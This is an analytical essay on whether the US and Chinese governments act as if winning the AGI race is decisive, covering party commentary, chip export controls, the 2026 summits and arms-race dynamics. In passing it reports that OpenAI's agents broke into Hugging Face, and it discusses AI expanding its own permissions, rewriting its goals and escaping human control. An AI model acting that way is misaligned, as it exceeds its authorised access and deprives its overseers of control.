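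Some Chinese commentators doubt that AI is as powerful as Americans think. When the Trump administration told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao replied that heavy investment had done little for productivity outside the technology industry. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) also reports his view that current models can handle only explicit, repetitive work. That view already looks dated, but a reader who accepted it would see no reason to race for superintelligence.

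Xi's most prominent speech on the subject in 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, was aimed at foreign governments. Xi said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). China also used the conference to promote a new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help poorer countries catch up. A country in second place has an obvious interest in arguing for cooperation, so the speech is weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

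According to Xinhua, the speech did address values, saying that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations and that people should shape its values using those that all humanity shares. The Party has long worried about foreign ideas reaching Chinese citizens through technology. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A leadership with that priority would fear an American AI that changed what Chinese people believed, even if the United States never threatened China with force. It would also have reason to fear a Chinese AI that the Party could not control.

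### The Qiushi article

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the party journal Qiushi ("Seeking Truth") published an article warning that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the article and collects American and Chinese reactions to it.

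Qiushi is the theoretical journal of the party's Central Committee, and officials read it to learn the party line. Its issue of the same date carried an article by Xi about the Asia-Pacific, which the state news agency Xinhua announced a day earlier in *第22期《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章* (2026). Officials must study Xi's articles as guidance. Articles by other people have less authority, but their publication shows that the editors thought the views were acceptable, and perhaps useful, for officials to read.

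Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs notes that other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. These interpretations can both be right, because a party journal can make an idea respectable years before a government acts on it, or even if it never does.

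The usual Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" is *zhineng baozha*, and *baozha* is the word used for a bomb exploding. Qiushi used *baofa*, which can describe a volcanic eruption, the outbreak of a war or a sudden burst of activity. Some Chinese readers understood it as an "intelligence burst", which could mean rapid progress in general, without AI designing its own successors. The warning about human survival is alarming on either reading, but only the stricter one, "explosion", implies that Qiushi accepted the mechanism American advocates of racing rely on.

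Like earlier party commentary, Qiushi did not call for slower development. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Qiushi's website published Zhong's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, which described loss of control as a risk that more and more people consider real and retold Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clips. But Zhong proposed speeding up regulation while continuing to develop AI, and blamed the break-in partly on America's market-led approach.

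Later commentary gives no sign of a sudden change. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, published in People's Daily two weeks after Qiushi's warning, Zhang Hongshi (2026) repeats Xi's instruction that AI must always remain under human control. Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, lists loss of control alongside deepfakes and misuse of data. Zhang recommends monitoring, safety tests, audits and human backup for high-risk systems, and does not mention an intelligence explosion.

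Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, has proposed a security rule that would also slow such an explosion. He told a conference on 20 November that AI may improve itself but must not approve its own evolution. He also wanted to stop AI from rewriting its ultimate goals, expanding its own permissions or gathering resources in a self-reinforcing loop, according to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026). If people had to approve every improvement, AI research could go only as fast as they could check it.

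Qiushi described a danger from AI itself, not from the United States. Chinese leaders who took it seriously would have a reason to seek an agreement with Washington. But they would also have accepted that AI might advance extremely fast, which would make a lead look decisive. They might then decide to hurry, especially if they trusted themselves more than they trusted American companies. Yu (2026) shows this kind of trust in *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, a commentary in Beijing Youth Daily. Yu argues that Westerners fear AI more than Chinese people do because capital controls their governments, whereas a strong state that represents the people can correct any force that threatens society.

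### What company founders say

Some Chinese company founders are much more direct about AGI than the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building it, according to a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 that Derek Thompson reports on in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a collection of interviews with specialists. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal. Although the meeting was private, a founder who needs investors' money has reason to sound ambitious in front of them.

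Several laboratories are also working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this field. According to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls self-improvement a critical path to AGI but warns that it would create new risks for human oversight. The company wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

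In September, 35 Chinese researchers published a scheme with five levels of self-improving AI, summarised in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Thompson notes that Chinese papers increasingly discuss "L5" systems, which could govern their own improvement without human intervention.

This is strong evidence that some of China's best engineers expect very capable AI, but weaker evidence that they expect the winner to take everything. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they expect machines that can do people's work but not machines that could overpower another country.

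Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. But he also said that they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American solutions to the hard problems of alignment and security. A company could not be content with that plan if it thought the first to reach AGI would win forever.

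The founders do not speak for the party leadership, but their aims still matter to it because the Chinese state can direct private companies, take stakes in them or take them over. If DeepSeek came close to AGI, the government could use the technology even if it had not wanted AGI beforehand.

### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026) said the government is more interested in making models cheaper to run, spreading them through the economy and putting AI into robots and vehicles. The Five-Year Plan makes AI-controlled robots and other machines a major priority. Chan also pointed out that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and a race to AGI. China therefore has good reason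 to compete in other areas, whatever its leaders think AGI would bring.

Sheehan, in Thompson's collection, says that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan thinks Americans tend to treat every new result or accident as a sign of how close AGI is, whereas China's leaders don't interpret the same events that way. He accepts that the two countries are in a real prisoner's dilemma, but he doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive strategic advantage.

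Sheehan was replying to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who, in Sheehan's paraphrase, has said that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave it permanently subservient. This is nearly the complete argument for racing, and it goes further than the White House's AI Action Plan or any of the Chinese texts above. Sheehan says nuclear security specialists find the claim very hard to accept.

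Jacob Stokes takes a position between the two camps in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security. He considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and concludes that the truth is a messy, changing mixture of them. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

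Stokes also argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The country that had it would need to use it to gain wealth, influence or military strength at a lower cost than other methods, which might sometimes be impossible. That country might also lose control of the system or suffer political upheaval at home. Stokes does not assume that the first country to build AGI could keep the other from following, since the last of his four phases of the future is a world where both have it. He also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which would make sense only if a country could recover from coming second.

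The strongest argument against these analysts is that adopting AI and pursuing AGI may be the same project. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, find that China's top state-funded AI institutes are exploring routes to AGI that don't depend on large language models alone. One is embodiment, in which AI learns by acting in real surroundings. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, likewise finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level intelligence to require contact with the physical world. If they are right, robots in Chinese factories are collecting experience that AGI will need, and Chan's evidence about robots doesn't show whether the government wants AGI.

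Some people close to the state have also asked for a national effort. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on the government's main advisory body, proposed giving AGI the status of "two bombs, one satellite". This Mao-era programme gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. The Politburo issued its statement on general AI the following month, though there is no evidence that Zhu's proposal caused it.

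Beijing also has a motive not to declare a race to AGI, since doing so would strengthen the Americans who want tighter chip controls and might invite sabotage. The government doesn't announce everything it achieves, either. Chan describes its effort to make its own chips as similar to the Manhattan Project, and Reuters, not the government, reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine. But self-sufficiency in chips was already a public goal and only the progress was secret, whereas a hidden race to AGI would require the government to conceal the goal as well.

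Public plans can do little to rule out a secret AGI programme in Beijing, because a government with such a programme would probably publish plans about AI adoption anyway. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a secret programme at 30 per cent. If a government with one would publish such plans 80 per cent of the time, and a government without one 95 per cent of the time, reading the plans should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 27 per cent.

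The plans are much better evidence of ordinary priorities. The party has about 100 million members and governs through provinces and cities whose officials compete to meet national targets. It cannot tell them all to promote AI adoption in public while pursuing AGI in secret. When local governments build training centres for robots or subsidise AI in factories, they are following instructions the central government meant.

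The texts cannot show how China's few top leaders talk in private, what military laboratories are working on, or how Xi would react if he came to believe that an American intelligence explosion was imminent. He might order a crash programme, as Stalin did after Hiroshima. Spending, chips and the movement of scientists would be harder to hide than intentions. The public evidence suggests that Beijing is funding several possible routes to AGI but has not made getting there first a national goal.

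### Putin's remark

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin told pupils in a broadcast lesson that whoever became the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". This is the most famous statement of the idea that AI's winner will take everything, although Russia was never likely to win. Americans have quoted it ever since as evidence of how rival governments think.

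They less often quote what Putin said next, which was that it would be undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly. He promised that if Russia led in AI, it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. He was encouraging children to study science rather than announcing a strategy, but at a government meeting on AI in May 2019 he said again that a country with a monopoly in AI would rule the world.

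Russia did not then behave like a country competing to rule the world. It adopted a national AI strategy in October 2019, but its government spent far less on AI than the largest American companies did. Its 2022 invasion of Ukraine led to sanctions that cut it off from advanced chips, and tens of thousands of technology workers left the country. Russia's main models, from the bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, trail the best American and Chinese ones.

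Putin may not have believed that AI would decide who ruled the world, or he may have believed it but cared more about Ukraine, or expected a short war with few consequences. In any of these cases, his dramatic statement was a poor guide to what his government would do. By November 2023 he was voicing a more defensive concern, that Western AI models ignored Russian culture and that letting foreign systems dominate in Russia would be unacceptable.

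### Countries that cannot win

The argument that losing the AI race would be permanent implies that most governments will lose permanently, whoever wins. They can align with one of the front-runners, try to stop anyone from gaining total power, or deny that the race will end.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took the last of these positions at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. She said Europe was not too late, because the frontier was constantly moving and global leadership was "still up for grabs". She was partly promoting European investment, but her remarks are also consistent with a belief that leads in AI are temporary.

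Britain has focused on preventing a loss of control. In a statement published on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improved itself without human direction. He called on all nations to agree that humans must always remain in control, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

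Burnham's proposal would protect Britain from a runaway AI more than from a dominant ally. A superpower could keep its AI under perfect human control, disclose every risk and still use it to dominate other countries. Britain relies on the United States for its security and most of its advanced AI, so it has much more to gain from asking the United States to be careful than from asking it not to win the AI race.

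## Whether governments act as if the winner takes all

A government that expected that finishing second in AI would mean permanent subjection would treat AI much as the United States treated the atomic bomb in 1943. It would pay whatever the project cost, gather scarce machines and scientists in a few guarded places, and stop selling its rival anything useful. By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had each done only some of this.

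| What a believer would do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Run or direct a crash programme | No state AGI project; companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 | No known project; the 2026 Five-Year Plan promises to "explore" paths to general AI |
| Concentrate computing power | Competing companies own most of it | No concerted move to centralise it |
| Impose secrecy | Left largely to the companies | Leading laboratories publish their models' weights |
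| Deny rivals key inputs consistently | Chip controls since October 2022, but H200 sales allowed since December 2025; limits on remote access from November 2026 | Sweeping rare-earth controls in October 2025, suspended a month later |
| Refuse to slow down | Yes; the safety accord of September 2026 is voluntary | Yes; targets for wider AI use in 2027 and 2030 |
| Prepare to sabotage a rival's AI | No public evidence | No public evidence |
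| Avoid agreements that limit it | Talks since September 2026, but no limits on development | The same |

Some of these are poor tests of whether a government thinks the winner takes all. A government that only wanted a strong technology industry would also refuse to slow down and avoid binding limits. Preparations for sabotage would be secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that there are none. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had hidden inside American power and water networks, but they thought it was preparing for a war or major crisis, not for an attack on AI. Pooled computing power, secrecy and a steady refusal to sell chips are better tests, because they require large sacrifices that make most sense if the stakes are extreme.

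### Money and computing power

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the competition between the two countries, cites the $490 billion figure from J.P. Morgan Research. That is about 1.6 per cent of American GDP, roughly four times the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October.

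The US government spends very little on advanced models by comparison. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together come to less than 0.2 per cent of what companies spent that year. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to connect federal supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. It does not aim to build AGI, although the executive order compares its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project.

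China spends far less than the United States. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, puts Chinese spending at $50 billion to $80 billion a year and American spending at over $1 trillion. The American figure must include more than J.P. Morgan counted or refer to a later year. The Chinese state has put its largest sums into chips. Its third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) to invest over many years, while a national AI fund created in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan.

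The lack of an American state project is therefore weak evidence, because a president who expected the winner to take everything might still leave the work to companies that were already spending this much. But company spending does not keep the work secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the leading American laboratories as vulnerable to spying and sabotage, and "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but a government that believed superintelligence would decide who ruled the world could hardly ignore it. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

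The administration also got rid of people it would have needed. In early 2025 its cost-cutting department targeted all federal employees still on probation. According to a Vox article that Rendall and colleagues cite, this meant dismissing most federal employees who worked on AI, including on its safety.

China's failure to pool its computing power is more revealing, because China has only about a seventh as much as the United States. If its leaders thought AGI would decide everything, they would have a strong reason to give their best chips to one team. Transformer considers centralised computing power necessary for any serious state-led attempt at the kind of AGI that Silicon Valley wants, but reports no concerted move to centralise it in China. Since 2022, the state's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has steered data centres towards provinces with cheap electricity, but these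 centres serve many companies and agencies.

China's laboratories also publish much of their best work, which American companies can then use. But the Chinese government has shown some interest in secrecy. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

### Four years of chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. A year later officials dropped the test of connection speed, which brought the A800 under the rule. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the administration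 restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it announced limits on exporting chips to most of the world, partly to stop China from getting them through other countries.

JPMorganChase attributes Biden's emphasis on denying China technology to an assumption that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China built it first. Officials repeatedly closed loopholes, which fits this explanation, at least from 2023 onwards, but would also fit an ordinary wish to keep useful military technology from a rival.

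Trump's chip export policy changed direction several times. His administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, dropped Biden's worldwide limits in May, and decided in July to allow H20 sales again. In August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from them. In November it agreed to delay a rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms for a year as part of a trade deal, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government.

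Jake Sullivan told the *New York Times* that the decision to sell H200 chips to China "is nuts." Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes the remark and defends the sale. It argues that the critics' worries depend on superintelligence being close, and that AI progress had reached a plateau. Progress in 2026 has disproved the second claim, but the first helps to interpret the decision. Selling the H200 to the main rival for a quarter of the proceeds is reasonable if officials think superintelligence is far away or that being first will not matter much, but not if they think chips might soon decide who rules the world.

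On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed another loophole, which had let Chinese laboratories rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without anyone exporting the chips to China. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chips with a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comment that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips.

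The two policies are consistent if the aim is to keep China somewhat behind while Nvidia still earns money there. This makes sense for protecting a valuable lead, but it is strange if the government is trying to prevent permanent defeat, because the H200 would help China most in the years when a small difference was supposed to be decisive.

### The summits and the accord

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The September and November meetings both produced statements on AI, but the two governments describe them differently.

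| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 24 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits; a channel for reporting incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits; a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control |

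The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. It also lists an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went a little further than either list, saying the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

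CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from getting worse. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counts technology competition among the questions the meeting left unresolved. According to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

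The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the call for human control of AI to Xi, and does not mention military AI or any reply from Trump on the subject. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but if the agreement exists only in his account, it will be hard for either country to hold the other to it.

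Between the two meetings, on 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

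A government that believed in a winner-take-all race could accept all of this. A channel for reporting incidents might stop an accident from starting a war, and keeping a human in charge of an attack does not slow research. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Audits might slow the companies a little, but a government that feared losing control of its own AI would want them, however much it feared China. The talks and the accord are therefore weak evidence either way. A limit on training new models, or inspections of each other's data centres, would be much stronger evidence that the two governments did not believe the winner would take all.

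### Why conduct and belief might not match

The simplest explanation for the H200 sale and the lack of secrecy is that the people in charge did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, openly held this view in 2025. The explanation is weaker for late 2026, when the administration was still offering China the H200 even though Bessent had reportedly argued that a China with superintelligence could leave the United States permanently subservient.

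Commercial pressure explains the chip sales well. Nvidia and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, campaigned against the export controls. According to JPMorganChase, leading companies told Washington that the restrictions reduced the revenue they needed to stay at the frontier. David Sacks gave a strategic reason for allowing the sales, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. An official can hold that view sincerely, but it assumes a long contest for customers. Commercial pressure does not explain why the government dismissed its own AI specialists.

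The United States also depends on China for rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and electronics. JPMorganChase thinks this dependence has made Washington reluctant to retaliate against China. Even a president certain that AI would decide everything might delay a blacklist rule to keep car and missile factories open, so the concession of November 2025 is poor evidence that Washington doubts the winner takes all.

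American policy also comes from several people who disagree. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick differed over chip restrictions, though Bessent later played this down, saying everyone was following the president's instructions. In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls than the administration's. JPMorganChase concludes that American policy no longer rests on a single assumption about where AI is going. If so, Washington has no single view, and some officials may accept the whole argument for racing but lose the internal debate.

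Others may believe that the winner takes all and fail to act on it. In June 2025, Axios set out the case for beating China to superhuman intelligence, then argued that Trump and his allies were putting that victory at high risk with their America First policies. Governments often neglect dangers they acknowledge, especially when acting would be expensive and the danger looks distant. This explanation is hard to disprove, since it would fit almost any conduct. But it becomes less convincing the cheaper the neglected measure was, and keeping a few hundred AI specialists on the payroll would have cost almost nothing.

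China's limited resources explain some of the mismatch. Its companies spend less than American ones because they have less capital and cannot buy the best chips. But a shortage of chips is also a reason to pool them, and China has not done so.

The few orders for the H200 are also difficult to reconcile with a race in which being first matters above all else. Beijing may value independence from American suppliers more than a quick gain in computing power, which would suggest that it expects the competition to last for many years. It may also fear that Washington would cut off the supply again. Bessent has an interest in reporting low sales, because they make the administration's policy look harmless. Still, Chinese laboratories were renting Nvidia chips abroad in the same period, so they evidently wanted more computing power than they could get at home, and the companies may be in more of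 a hurry than the state.

### Whether the race story makes itself true

Rendall and colleagues argue that the idea of a race to superintelligence may itself be the greatest danger. In their view, only Washington appears to be promoting the idea, and the H200 sales suggest that even Washington has not consistently acted on it. But if China came to believe in the race, it might feel compelled to join. The United States could then lose, provoke a war, or help create an AI that no one could control.

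How much a false belief intensifies a race depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races by assuming that each state matches some fraction of its rival's effort. Suppose the United States wrongly believes that China is racing and adds 10 units of effort. If each country matches 30 per cent of the other's increase, American effort eventually rises by 11 units and Chinese effort by about 3. If each matches 90 per cent, the increases are about 53 and 47. China is then racing, so the original belief appears correct.

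The best-documented reactions concern trade. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports of memory for AI chips, and a day later China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons, to the United States. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued its rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms, and ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended these measures in November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists an end to Chinese "retaliation" against American chip companies among China's concessions. Rare-earth shipments were still a problem in September 2026, when the White House said it was working with China on shortages.

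In these cases the United States yielded to Chinese pressure and eased some of its efforts to deny China technology, at least for a time, because China could hurt it in return. That is the opposite of an escalating spiral, but it also gave both countries a reason to depend less on each other. They are clearly racing to become self-sufficient in chips and minerals, and each side's controls have sped up the race.

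Chinese moves have also affected American policy on AI itself. After China published its 2017 plan, American defence officials cited China's ambitions when they asked technology companies for help. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. China was only one reason for the increase. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model, so the model can hardly have been the cause.

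There is much less evidence that American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy on AGI. The complaint about the AI Action Plan that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai was one person's remark, and official policy did not visibly change. Three days after the White House released its plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation for international cooperation on AI. The AI+ Initiative followed a month later and, according to Transformer, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but the Politburo had already done so in 2023.

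The idea that the winner takes all has had clearer effects on debate inside the United States. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. The idea made cooperation more awkward, but the two governments still agreed within months to hold regular talks.

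American controls may even slow China down. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Even if a government responded by trying harder, it could not quickly produce the missing chips.

The warning from Rendall and colleagues is therefore still a conjecture about AGI, and they word it as one. The evidence so far suggests that Beijing has responded weakly to American slogans, but it could respond much more strongly to an actual American crash programme. Stalin had known about the Manhattan Project for years before Hiroshima prompted his crash programme, and Chinese leaders might likewise wait for proof that the technology was decisive. That proof could come from a demonstration of American AI, or from Washington suddenly acting as if the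 winner takes all, which it has not done so far.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to lower this risk by sharing what it learns about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. It did not need to trust Soviet intentions, because secure Soviet weapons made it safer. A government that expected the winner to take everything would have the same reason to share AI control methods with China, since a Chinese loss of control could destroy the winner too.
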